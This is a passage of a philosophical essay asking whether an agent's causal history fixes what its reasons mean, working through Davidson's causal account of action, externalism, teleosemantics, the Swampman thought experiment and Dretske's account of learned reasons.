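# Whether an agent's history settles what its reasons mean

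## What it means for a past to settle the meaning of a reason

People act for reasons, and their reasons are about things. When someone packs an umbrella because it may rain, their thought counts in favour of the umbrella only because it is about rain. Philosophers of action study the link between a reason and the action it explains, while philosophers of mind and language study what makes a thought or a word be about one thing rather than another. Both fields face the question of whether the past that gave an agent its reasons, through processes such as evolution, upbringing, learning and conversation, settles what those reasons mean. Philosophers disagree over whether it does, or whether the agent's present make-up, or even what happens afterwards, also plays a part.

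Suppose that Joan, at twenty-five, promised her father that she would look after the family orchard. She thought of the promise as a small kindness to an anxious man. He died soon afterwards, and she has pruned the trees every winter for thirty years. She now thinks the promise kept her in the valley, and some years she resents it. When her children ask why she still prunes the trees, she tells them that she promised.

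Suppose Joan promised her father thirty years ago that she would look after the orchard. Does that past fix what her reason means now, and so what counts as acting on it? For example, is she looking after the orchard if she digs up the dying trees and plants new ones? A second question is whether the past also fixes what the reason will mean when she is eighty, or whether its meaning can change. A third is whether the past makes the reason hers. Her fear of wasps has a past too, since her brother drummed it into her, but she may well regard it as something that merely happened to her. These questions can have different answers. Joan's past might settle exactly what her promise was about and still leave her free to disown it, or she might wholeheartedly endorse a reason whose meaning has drifted far from what her father had in mind.

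The content of a mental state, word or internal signal is what it is about, and so what would make it true, false or satisfied. For example, a belief that today is sunny might be false if it were instead a belief that today is hot, even if the weather were the same (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The causal history of a state or agent consists of the past events that produced it, including evolution, learning, training and contact with things and other speakers.

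A justifying reason, which many philosophers call a "normative" reason, is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which an agent acts, whether or not it is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both count in favour of it and motivate her. A corrupt Chancellor might act because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case her motivating reason would not help justify the tax. Other facts explain an action without being either kind of reason. Perhaps Joan's father pressed her for the promise because he had gone hungry as a boy. That helps to explain the pruning, but Joan does not prune in the light of it and may never have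 heard of it. A causal history can explain what somebody does without supplying any of her reasons, so anyone who holds that the past settles a reason needs to explain which part of the past settles it, and how.

### Reasons as causes

Modern discussion of how a reason explains an action starts from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson held that whenever someone acts for a reason, he has a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") towards actions of a certain kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the primary reason. The attitude may be a moral conviction or a passing whim; a man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. So the pair shows only that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view,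 which Davidson admitted was a "somewhat anaemic" sense of justification.

A primary reason explains an action only under a description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that someone is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wanting to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, even though these were the same action. Similarly, Joan may carry canker to a neighbour's trees on her saw, but her promise is not a reason for doing that.

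Davidson further claims that the primary reason causes the action, and his argument concerns what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Joan favours keeping promises, likes an hour out of the house, and believes that pruning serves both ends, but she may be going out this morning for only one of these reasons. A person can have a reason and do what it favours without acting for that reason. So the fit between Joan's action and her beliefs and attitudes doesn't establish that she acted because she had them, and Davidson took the missing element to be causation. Speaks (2004) notes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main support for this step is the lack of a real alternative. The argument is therefore more a challenge than a proof, and it can be answered by explaining the "because" in some other way.

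Most philosophers of action at the time thought that they could do without causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the view he was attacking as holding that to explain an action by reasons is to show how it fits a larger pattern of rational behaviour, which is different from finding its cause. Elizabeth Anscombe had given the most influential statement of this approach in *Intention* (1957), drawing on Wittgenstein's later work. She proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking why, the answers are that he is working a pump, that he is pumping to fill the cistern of a house, and that he is filling it to poison the people who live there with water he knows is foul.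 Each answer is a wider description of what he is doing, and together they lay out his intention without mentioning any inner event that set the arm going. Anscombe allowed that mental events sometimes cause actions, but she denied that giving a reason consists in naming such an event.

Davidson granted that a reason redescribes the action and gives it a place in a pattern. He denied that this excludes causes, because people often redescribe events in terms of their causes, as when they say that an injured man was burned. He then considered an example from A. I. Melden, another philosopher of the Wittgensteinian school. A driver nears a turning, knows that he ought to signal, knows how to, and raises his arm. Calling this "signalling" places the movement among the rules of the road. But even with all the surroundings that Melden cites in place, the driver might have raised his arm to wave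 to a friend. The need to signal would then be a reason for him to raise his arm, but not the reason why he raised it. The pattern explains the action only if it includes the link between the reason and the action, and in that case it takes for granted what needed explaining.

This refutes the claim that redescription rules out causes. It does not show that being caused by the right beliefs and attitudes is enough to make a movement an intentional action, and Davidson later gave a counterexample. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and want caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. The belief and want must cause the movement "in the right way", and Speaks wonders whether that phrase leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained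 as his opponents' is.

The causal view prevailed anyway, and *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, reports that philosophers now often treat it as an obvious truth. Hieronymi (2011) is among those who still object. In *Reasons for Action*, she argues that Davidson's answer has caused confusion about reasons and made it hard to see where the agent's own reasons belong in the explanation of what she does. Joan, for example, cites the promise when asked for her reason, whereas Davidson's primary reason is a pair of her states of mind. The obvious link between the two is the content of her belief, which is about the promise. Her belief and attitude may cause the pruning, but they make sense of it only because of what they are about (whether what they are about also helps cause the pruning is a further problem). Davidson's "because" settles which of her reasons Joan acted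 on but leaves open what made her belief a belief about that promise and that orchard.

### Why content might depend on history

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker. The best-known argument for it is in Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from H2O without a laboratory. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry. An Earthling and his double on Twin Earth match in every internal respect (ignoring the water in their bodies), and both say that water quenches thirst. Putnam judged that the Earthling's word refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ. If he is right, nothing inside the two men settles what their words refer to. Tyler Burge and others extended the point from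 words to thoughts. If the Earthling wants water, for example, a glass of XYZ will not give him what he wants.

A word's meaning can depend on the speaker's surroundings without depending on his past. The past matters when we ask which surroundings count. If the Earthling is flown to Twin Earth in his sleep, he will call the liquid by his bed "water" when he wakes. Most philosophers who accept Putnam's verdict think he is mistaken, because his word still refers to the stuff he learned it from.

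In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke had already argued that what a name refers to depends on its past. He rejected the idea that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Many people know of Kurt Gödel only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man called Schmidt had really found the proof and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript, the description would fit Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel. On Kripke's alternative, someone first names a person or thing, and others pick the name up and pass it on, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A later speaker refers to Gödel because of this chain, even if he has forgotten where he heard the name. A speaker without that intention starts a new chain, as when someone hears about Napoleon and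 calls his pet aardvark "Napoleon". Kripke offered this as a better picture and did not claim to have a finished theory.

Both arguments rest on judgments about imagined cases, and both concern reference, or what a word or thought picks out. They make it plausible that Joan's thoughts are about this orchard, rather than a perfect replica in the next county, because this is the one she has dealt with. They give much weaker support to the claim that the past settles what "looking after" requires, or what it is to keep faith with the dead.

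A historical theory of content holds that content depends at least partly on causal history. Kripke's picture of names is one such theory, and teleosemantics is another. Teleosemantics ties content to the function of a state, or of the system that makes or uses it, and that function usually comes from selection or learning. Its main attraction is that it can account for mistakes. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street might take it for a cat. If his mental state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about paper as well as cats, and he would have made no mistake. But a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because such glands were selected for doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleosemantics notes that its defenders tend to accept that two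 creatures could be physical replicas from the skin inwards and still differ in what their thoughts refer to.

A structural theory denies that an agent's history settles what its reasons mean, because it makes content depend only on a system's current organisation and dispositions. In its favour, whatever moves Joan's arm this morning has to be there this morning, and a replica of Joan in the same orchard would saw the same branches, so it seems pointless to add that the two act on different thoughts. However, present dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, and a structural theorist has to distinguish errors from correct uses without looking at where either came from. Davidson's Swampman, a duplicate with no past, is the hardest case for both kinds of theory. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that replicas share a "narrow" content while their thoughts may refer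 to different things.

### Correction, change and retroactive fixing

Even if the past settles some content, Joan could mean any of three things when she says "I see now what I was promising".

She may be making a correction, which means finding out what a state meant all along. For example, she might learn from an old letter that her father always counted the walled plot across the lane as part of the orchard. She may instead be reporting a change of content, in which a state takes on a new meaning from some time on but its earlier meaning stays the same. This would be the case if her family had gradually come to use "looking after the orchard" to mean keeping the land from being sold. Or she may be claiming retroactive fixing, in which later events help determine what a state meant at an earlier time. On this view, even if neither she nor her father ever considered the beehives, her thirty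 years of tending them help make it true that the promise covered the hives from the start.

We can tell the cases apart by imagining an investigator who, on the day of the promise, knew everything about the world up to then. She could have told Joan about the walled plot. Her account of what the words meant that day would still be correct after the family's usage changed. About the hives she could have given no answer, or only a partial one, however much she knew, which is why many philosophers find retroactive fixing hard to accept. The difference matters to Joan. If the letter corrects her, she has been failing to keep her promise for thirty years, through no fault of her own. If the content changed, she kept the promise she made and now acts on a reason her father never gave her.

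Changes of content are common and can happen without anyone intending them. Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to object to Kripke on this point. The name once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding, though every speaker in the chain may have meant to keep using it as before. So even a name's origin does not settle its later meaning.

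Friedrich Nietzsche made a much broader claim of this sort in the second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He wrote that a thing's origin and its eventual usefulness are entirely separate, because stronger powers keep taking over what exists and turning it to new purposes. Using punishment as his example, he distinguished the procedure, which is fairly stable, from its meaning, which is fluid, and he supposed that the procedure was older than its use for punishing anyone. People have since used it to make an offender harmless, repay a creditor, spread fear, mock a beaten enemy and jog the memory of those who watch. By Nietzsche's day these purposes had grown together so thoroughly that he thought it impossible to say exactly why people punish, and he concluded that only something without a history can be defined.

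If Nietzsche is right, nobody can infer the present purpose of a practice from its first one, and a historical theory that looked only to origins would fail. But in his account, the later purposes come from later history, as one takeover follows another, so the account does not support a structural theory. It is also not a problem for the better versions of teleosemantics. Nietzsche applied his claim to bodily organs as well, and defenders of selected functions have replied to it directly. Natural selection shaped the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but its flippers no longer have that function. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore propose that recent selection determines what a trait is for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports.

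Nietzsche's examples also show meanings changing rather than being fixed retroactively. He says that a new use obscures or wipes out the old meaning, which is compatible with the old meaning having been fixed before the new use. Extending his account from punishment to thought is harder still. Punishment gets its purposes from people who already want things and already interpret the procedure in some way. Their own wants and thoughts cannot all get their content from an interpreter, because that interpreter's thoughts would then need an interpreter too.

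## Swampman, the duplicate with no past

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements. By pure coincidence, and out of different molecules, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves just as Davidson did. He leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to return their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles there, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

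Davidson thought there was still a difference. Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he cannot remember the house. When he makes the sound "house", he does not mean what Davidson meant by it, since he did not learn the sound in a setting that would give it that or any other meaning. Davidson went further, saying he could not see how his replica meant anything by its sounds or had any thoughts. Few philosophers dispute the claim about memory, since nobody can remember a house they have never come across. The claim that Swampman has no thoughts at all is much stronger. Davidson softened it in a footnote, writing that an accidental or artificial creature could think, but that Swampman would first need time to acquire a causal history.

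Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, had told a similar story in 1984 about stray molecules that happen to form your exact double. She also denied that the double would have beliefs, hopes or fears, but for a different reason. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with the duplicate's missing personal past, while she was more concerned with its missing evolutionary past.

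Many readers had the opposite reaction to both stories. They found it obvious that the duplicate thinks, and they turned the case into an objection to historical theories of content:

1. When he first appears, Swampman has no causal history. He has no ancestors, has learned nothing and has had no contact with things or speakers.
2. If a state can have content only by having the right causal history, then none of Swampman's states has content.
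3. Some of Swampman's states do have content. For example, he believes that he is standing in water and wants to reach dry ground.
4. So a state can have content without having the right causal history.

The argument is valid, and its success depends almost entirely on the claim that Swampman thinks. That claim is supported by an intuition, and there is little evidence about how many people share it. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, Ryder describes an informal survey of colleagues who, like him, want to explain the mind in terms that fit the natural sciences. He found that Swampman was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. He gives no numbers, and philosophers who already reject a theory are a poor guide to what people in general would say about an apparent counterexample to it.

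A few philosophers doubt the story itself. *Why Swampman Would Not Even Get as Far as Thinking It Was Davidson* argues that the thought experiment undermines itself, because Swampman appears suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. Millikan passes on, as "comic relief", the biologists' complaint that you can't make a molecule like haemoglobin by throwing its parts together, because it takes a long chain of reactions in the right order. But the Swampman objection only requires that a duplicate without a past be possible, not that lightning be a plausible way to make one.

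### How teleosemantics gives a signal its content

In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) describes the basic mechanism of teleosemantics in terms of two connected systems. A producer generates a state, R, and a consumer responds to R with a behaviour, B. R has the content C if and only if C is the condition under which B will fulfil the consumer's biological function.

In a frog, the producer is the optic tectum, a visual area of the brain, and the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue. When something small moves across the frog's view, the tectum sends a signal and the tongue snaps toward it. The function of the tongue-snapping system is to catch insects. A snap can do this only if a flying insect is where the tongue strikes, so the signal means that a flying insect is there. A pellet flicked past the frog may trigger the same signal, and the frog may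 swallow it. The signal is then false because the condition for a successful snap was not met.

The frog's tongue-snapping system uses the signal as a sign of an insect simply by doing what works when an insect is there, so the frog doesn't need to understand the signal. A signal can therefore get its content from the system that uses it, even if that system has no thoughts. This avoids the regress that would arise if every thought needed another thought to interpret it.

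The theory depends on the past because of how it defines "function". On the standard version, a trait has the function of producing an effect if and only if the trait was selected in the past because it produced that effect. Papineau allows for several kinds of selection, including the selection of cultural traits and perhaps of connections in a single brain, but all of them take time. The same scheme applies to people, so if human planning has the function of satisfying desires, a belief is true in the conditions where acting on it would satisfy those desires.

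Suppose the lightning makes a frog. Its tectum sends the same signals, its tongue makes the same movements, and it swallows just as many flies. But no process selected its tongue-snapping for catching insects, so that isn't its function. There is then no condition under which a snap fulfils its function, and the signal has no content. When the duplicate frog swallows a pellet, it hasn't made a mistake. The same is true of Swampman, though his signals are far more complicated.

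Papineau admits that this looks like a bad result, and not only because it is counterintuitive. We attribute content to the frog's signal because doing so lets us predict when the frog will snap and when snapping will get it a fly. Attributing content to the duplicate frog's signal would let us make the same predictions. Some rival theories therefore keep the mechanism and drop the history. According to "success semantics", a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the agent's desires, and a desire is satisfied by whatever typically results from it and ends it. Other theorists keep biological functions but define them by what helps an organism to flourish now. Both approaches imply that Swampman has thoughts, so a defender of the historical version has to explain what the history adds.

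### Real kinds and the swamp cow

Millikan begins with the worry that the dispute is merely verbal. William James described campers arguing over whether a man who circled a tree had "gone round" a squirrel that kept to the far side of the trunk. The man had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never behind it, so the answer depended on which of these "going round" meant. An ordinary thinker has an evolutionary past, a personal past, the right brain wiring, and the right dispositions towards the world. Swampman has only the wiring and perhaps the dispositions, so it might seem that we can simply decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

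Millikan answers that a science needs categories that support predictions. She defines a "real kind" as a group about which we can make a variety of inductions that are fairly reliable, and not by accident. Gold is a real kind because all gold has the same inner constitution. A species is a real kind because its members copy their genes from a common stock and selection keeps removing harmful variations, so they resemble each other. Swampman and Davidson belong to one real kind because they have the same inner constitution, and you and Davidson belong to another because you are both human. No real kind narrower than "physical object" includes both you and Swampman, so human psychology does not apply to him. Millikan holds that beliefs and desires are historical kinds, as humanity is.

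One could object that we can predict a lot about Swampman from what we know of humans. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, so his duplicate probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference but says it depends on the stipulation that Swampman copies Davidson. Nothing in nature connects Swampman with humans in general, and we could turn him into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower one molecule at a time without crossing a boundary that matters.

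This shows that Swampman is not human, but frogs are not human either, and they have signals about flies. Even if no science covers Swampman, he may still think, just as he may still be wet. Millikan also argues that he has no thoughts because nothing in his head has a purpose, and activity without a purpose is not thinking. Anyone who finds it obvious that Swampman thinks will deny that thinking requires a purpose.

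In "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996), Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, compares Swampman to a duplicate cow made by lightning. Biologists classify animals by descent, so the duplicate is not a cow, although most of us would call it one on sight. If that reaction does not refute the biologists, our reaction to Swampman should not refute a theory of content. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks what difference it makes whether we defer to the biologists' usage. A farmer could still milk Swampcow, because giving milk does not depend on descent the way being a cow does. Critics of teleosemantics think that having beliefs is more like giving milk.

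Fred Dretske tried to shift the intuition with an example about a car. As Ryder reports it, a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The duplicate's fuel gauge does not represent how much petrol is in the tank, because indicating that is not its function. Many people will agree about the gauge. However, a normal gauge gets its function from its designers, and the critics deny that a mind needs anything like a designer to have thoughts.

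### What present dispositions leave open

Millikan has a better argument, directed at the structural alternative. A structural theorist could say that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he is disposed to apply them to. Jerry Fodor defended a view like this in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), where a thought means, roughly, whatever would cause it in the possible situations closest to the thinker's actual one. Water has not yet caused Swampman to say "water", but it would if he came across some, and Fodor thinks this is enough for his word to mean water.

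Millikan asks which possible situations count in settling what Swampman's thoughts are about. The theorist has to consider what Swampman would do in other situations, because what actually happens to him is not enough. He may never come across any molybdenum, and he may once mistake his wife's sister for his wife in the garden and never find out. But in some possible situations his wife wears a disguise made to fool him, or farmers grow only oblong orange apples, or he visits a theme park full of mechanical rabbits. If all these situations count, his thought of a rabbit is also about machines. If only "normal" ones count, the theorist has to say what they are normal for. Millikan thinks that for an ordinary person the answer must come from the history that trained his concepts, but Swampman has no such history.

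This is a serious problem for structural theories because it concerns how they can allow for error at all, whether by Davidson or by Swampman. But Millikan says openly that she is shifting the burden of proof. She rejects several ways of picking out the relevant situations and challenges others to find a better one, without showing that nobody could. A structural theorist might also accept some vagueness. Perhaps Swampman's thoughts of rabbits, like ours, are only roughly about rabbits.

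### Water, swamp people and the actual world

By the 1990s, defenders of teleosemantics had a standard reply to Swampman, which was that a powerful scientific theory can overrule an intuition about a strange case. David Papineau had given this reply, but in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), he explains that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him think again by asking whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. If they have no beliefs, desires or plans, it seems that it might be. Papineau first thought of answering that swamp people could still be conscious. But most people who eat meat think that cows are conscious, and on the usual view, killing a person is worse because a person has plans, relationships and projects.

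David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar point about self-interest. In their example, surgeons replace a damaged part of your brain with an implant. By a fluke, they use one that formed overnight from passing molecules instead of the one the technicians made. If it restores your ability to form beliefs, you are unlikely to mind where it came from.

Papineau replied by distinguishing the role we associate with a word from whatever fills that role. We think of water as the clear, tasteless, drinkable stuff, and chemists discovered that H2O fills this role. Similarly, we think of beliefs as states that guide behaviour, and teleosemantics is the claim that, in the actual world, states with a history of selection fill that role. A traveller dying of thirst would be happy to find a pool of XYZ, the water substitute from the Twin Earth story, but this is no evidence against the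 chemistry of water. In the same way, we would care about swamp people, and it would be wrong to eat them, because they have states that play the role of beliefs, but teleosemantics is still true of the thinkers that actually exist. Papineau conceded that if many swamp people really existed, they would refute teleosemantics.

This reply makes the objection harmless, but it also weakens the theory. In 2001, Papineau was even willing to allow that swamp people have beliefs, if "belief" means whatever fills the role in the situation under discussion. In that case, the past does not settle what a thought is about in every possible thinker. Having a history is just a feature of the kind of state that happens to fill that role in our world.

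Peter Schulte raised another difficulty in 2020, which Papineau sets out in his later paper. We accept H2O as the nature of water because it explains why water boils, flows and dissolves things as it does. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but nobody thinks that is its nature. A brain state's present structure, which Swampman shares, explains what the state does now, and a history of selection does not seem to.

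Papineau's 2022 answer is that the essence of a kind explains why certain features keep occurring together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, can swoop, and have large mouths or beaks. Each animal's internal make-up explains why it has those features, but they occur together in such different animals because the need to catch insects in flight shaped them all. Papineau thinks representation is the same sort of kind. Eyes have evolved separately dozens of times, but the systems that use them share many features. For example, they recognise the same thing from different angles, build their final signals out of simpler ones and improve through conditioning. Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances explains why these features occur together, so Papineau takes it to be the essence of representation. He now says that Swampman definitely would not represent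 anything.

I think the explanation is good as far as it goes, but a critic can accept it and still hold that selection is the usual cause of representation rather than part of what representation is.

 

Papineau holds that only something shaped by selection can be an insect-catching flier of this kind. If lightning made a swallow that lived on gnats, many people would say he had mistaken how such animals come about for what they are.

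### The first animal to have a signal

Papineau's comparison with water relies on there being no real swamp creatures. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many. At some time in the past, no animal represented anything. Then a chance mutation gave one animal, whom Peters calls C1, an inner state that occurred when a certain thing was nearby and made her respond in a way that helped her survive. Her offspring inherited the state. Teleosemantics gives it content in them, because it has a history of selection, though only one generation long, but not in C1, who has no such history even though she behaves just as they do. Peters adds that every type of representation must have had a first bearer, so a theorist cannot ignore C1 as a lone exception for the sake of simplicity.

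This rules out the reply that the problem cases are all imaginary, but it also loses much of what made Swampman persuasive. Swampman seems to have opinions about philosophy and to want to get dry, whereas C1 has one crude new state, and few people will feel certain that this state is about anything. A defender of teleosemantics can say that content, like baldness, comes by degrees, and that C1 comes just before content begins. Even if every type of representation had a first bearer, first bearers are also very rare compared with their descendants.

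### History as one factor among several

Jackman, in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, rejects the choice in the arguments so far between treating history as essential to content and treating it as irrelevant. He starts from two intuitions that many people share: that an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth mean different things by "water", and that Swampman thinks. Davidson kept the first and gave up the second. Fodor did the reverse, with the slogan "Scissor cuts paper, Swampman eats Twins". Jackman points out that any contradiction must be between the theories philosophers build on these intuitions, because judgments about two different cases cannot contradict each other.

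On Jackman's view, we interpret people by looking at how they have used a word and how they are disposed to use it, and past use usually counts for more. The Earthling would call XYZ "water", but he has only ever applied the word to H2O, and he assumes that water is a single kind of stuff, so his past use outweighs his disposition. Swampman has no past use to outweigh his disposition to call water "water", so we can take him to mean water. Jackman distinguishes this lack of a causal history from a history of contact with nothing.

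Jackman can therefore accept the whole argument from Swampman and still hold that, for those who have a past, content depends partly on it. He accepts that a duplicate that formed on an empty planet 20,000 years ago could not think about Berkeley, but holds that it might think about toasters, because what makes something a toaster is mainly what it is for. His view assumes that a word's past matters only because of its part in how we interpret each other. Millikan would reject this assumption, and her question about which dispositions count applies to Jackman's Swampman as much as to Fodor's.

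The appeal to interpretation is awkward for Davidson because it was originally his. Much of his philosophy of language concerns a "radical interpreter", who has to work out a speaker's language without a dictionary or any knowledge of its past. She observes which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances, assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things, and builds a theory of what each sentence means. Davidson held that what such an interpreter could learn is all there is to meaning. But she could interpret Swampman, since he says "It's raining" when it rains and her method doesn't require her to ask when he learned to say it.

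Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig pointed out this tension. Goldberg (2012), in *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning*, argues that it goes deeper than they saw, because Davidson was committed to two incompatible accounts of meaning. Both link the meaning of words to a suitable subject's responses to them in suitable conditions, but one concerns responses the subject could have and the other concerns responses the subject did have. This difference matters little for most speakers, but it is crucial for Swampman because an interpreter could make sense of his words even if nobody, including him, had yet responded to them. So Davidson's verdict on Swampman does not follow from his theory of interpretation, and he needs a separate reason for it.

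### Meaning by accident

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of artificial agents, arrives at the same choice from a different starting point. In *Teleosemantics!*, he proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. On this view, although a map and its territory match each other equally well, only the map is about the other, because the mapmaker adjusts it to fit the land. He later wrote that his theory could comfortably ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that no process had ever optimized those thoughts. Demski replies in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimized". Something is "historically-optimized" if there was an optimizer in its past, such as a person or natural selection. It is "structurally-optimized" if we can predict many of its features well by supposing that it serves a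 purpose, wherever it came from. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense.

If structural optimization is enough to give Swampman's thoughts meaning, it seems that a random patch of gas can have meaning too. The universe contains so much gas, passing through so many arrangements, that somewhere some of it will briefly spell out "1+1=2", and that patch would then mean that one and one make two. One might object that nobody could predict the behaviour of gas by supposing that it carries messages. Demski replies that the supposition works very well for this patch at this moment, and that we need to be able to consider things individually, though he has some doubt about this. He concludes that either sense is defensible and that we can choose the one whose result we mind less.

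A commenter on the post suggests that Swampman differs from the gas because he has a complete set of producers and consumers. The gas has neither, since no system made its pattern to guide anything and none uses it. This seems right, and it shows that a structural theory need not assign meaning to every chance pattern. But such a theory still faces Millikan's problem, because the theorist must say what the consumer needs a signal to match without appealing to what the consumer evolved or learned to do. The commenter concedes that several possible consumers might fit the same producer equally well.

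### Swampman's first day

Even if Swampman starts with no thoughts, he might soon acquire them. Demski suggests that as Swampman looked around, his brain would soon begin to improve the fit between his thoughts and the world, and that this would count as optimization with a history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes that content requires structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Swampman could meet this condition once some of his states persisted because of what they did for him. Millikan, by contrast, holds that evolution determines how an individual's learning gives his thoughts their reference, so no amount of learning would be enough for a creature without ancestors.

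Michael Tye once suggested that Swampman's states gain content when they track things in surroundings where he is functioning well. Peters objects with an example in which C1 always runs from harmless slithering creatures. Running wastes her energy, so on Tye's view her inner state is not about the creatures. Then the creatures catch a disease that would kill her, and running becomes useful. Her state now gains content, although nothing in her has changed. A historical theorist may not mind this, since outside events already affect content on historical theories. But on any theory in which Swampman acquires thoughts gradually, he will likewise start to believe something at some point without he or anyone else noticing.

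Before that moment, it is hard to see how he could act for a reason. Suppose he steps out of the cold water onto the bank. A state just like Davidson's desire to be dry and one just like his belief about the bank cause the step. But on Davidson's account of action, a reason consists of an actual belief and favourable attitude. If Swampman has neither, he has no motivating reason, and his step is no more intentional than the climber's loosening grip. The cold may still count in favour of his getting out, if he can suffer from it, so he could have a justifying reason that he can't act on. Jackman finds it hard to believe that Swampman couldn't act for a reason, since we then couldn't hold him responsible for anything he did that day.

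Ryder tries to soften the result. He thinks the brain builds working models of the things that shape it, and a model represents whatever it was built from. Swampman's model of Davidson's house was built from nothing and fits the house by luck, as a rock might happen to be shaped like a house. But he can still use it to find the door, so Ryder lets us assign the model a "pragmatic" content and say that Swampman opened the door because he expected to see his mother. Ryder also argues that Swampman has beliefs and desires, since some of his states track his surroundings and others guide his movements, even though none of them is strictly true or false. This lets us talk about Swampman in the usual way, but it does not give him a reason in the full sense. A motivating reason is a consideration, and a state that nothing could make true or false does not provide him with one.

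Yet Swampman's body moves exactly as Davidson's would have, and from the same physical causes. If only Davidson acts for reasons, because only his thoughts have content, then content makes no difference to how the body moves. This is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks we act because of what we believe. Structural theories avoid the problem in this case because they give both men the same thoughts, or at least thoughts that play the same part in what they do.

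Some reasons depend on the agent's past, whichever theory of content is right. Suppose the lightning duplicates Joan, who promised her father she would look after his orchard. The duplicate goes out to prune the trees, and when Joan's children ask why, she says she promised. If a structural theory is right, she is acting on a belief about a promise, but the belief is false because she never promised anyone anything. If Davidson is right, she doesn't even have a false belief. Either way, she lacks the justifying reason Joan had, which was the promise itself.

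## The animal whose learning gives it a reason

If an agent's past settles what its thoughts are about, it is hard to see how the content of those thoughts could help explain what its body does now. Nerves and muscles respond to the body's current state, which is why Swampman moves just as Davidson would. Fred Dretske tried to solve this problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He pictured a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but a nonsense word at the same pitch would have shattered the glass too. *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, which criticizes his solution, quotes a later paper in which he wrote that we can reject "at the outset" any theory on which a thing's meaning makes no causal difference. This was a demanding standard for Dretske, who thought that meaning comes from the past. *It Is What You Think* quotes a comparison he made in 1990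 to a brick from Hoboken, which breaks a window just as any other brick would. He used it to express the worry that beliefs might move us even if it makes no difference that they are beliefs.

### How the bird learns to turn away

Dretske's answer depends on learning. In one of his examples, a young bird eats a few monarch butterflies, finds them disgusting and avoids them from then on. Monarchs taste foul because they store a substance from the milkweed they feed on. Lockery and Stich (1989) go through the account in detail in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*.

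Even before the bird learned anything, the sight of a monarch put its brain into a certain state, which we can call the orange signal. In Dretske's terms, the signal "indicates" monarchs, much as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. On the strict definition in Ludwig (1993), *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state indicates a condition if and only if, given certain fixed background conditions, the probability of that condition is one when the state occurs. A belief can be false, but a state cannot indicate something that isn't so, which is why indication is not yet content. Indication is also very common. If the tree grew in a dry place, the same ring may also indicate a wet year.

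At first the signal does not keep the bird away from monarchs. The bird pecks one and gets a bad taste, which doesn't happen when it pecks a brown moth, so the result of pecking depends on what is in front of the bird. Learning therefore connects the orange signal, rather than one of the bird's many other brain states, to the movement of turning away, and it does so because of what the signal indicates. If the signal had occurred just as often in front of moths, the connection would not have formed.

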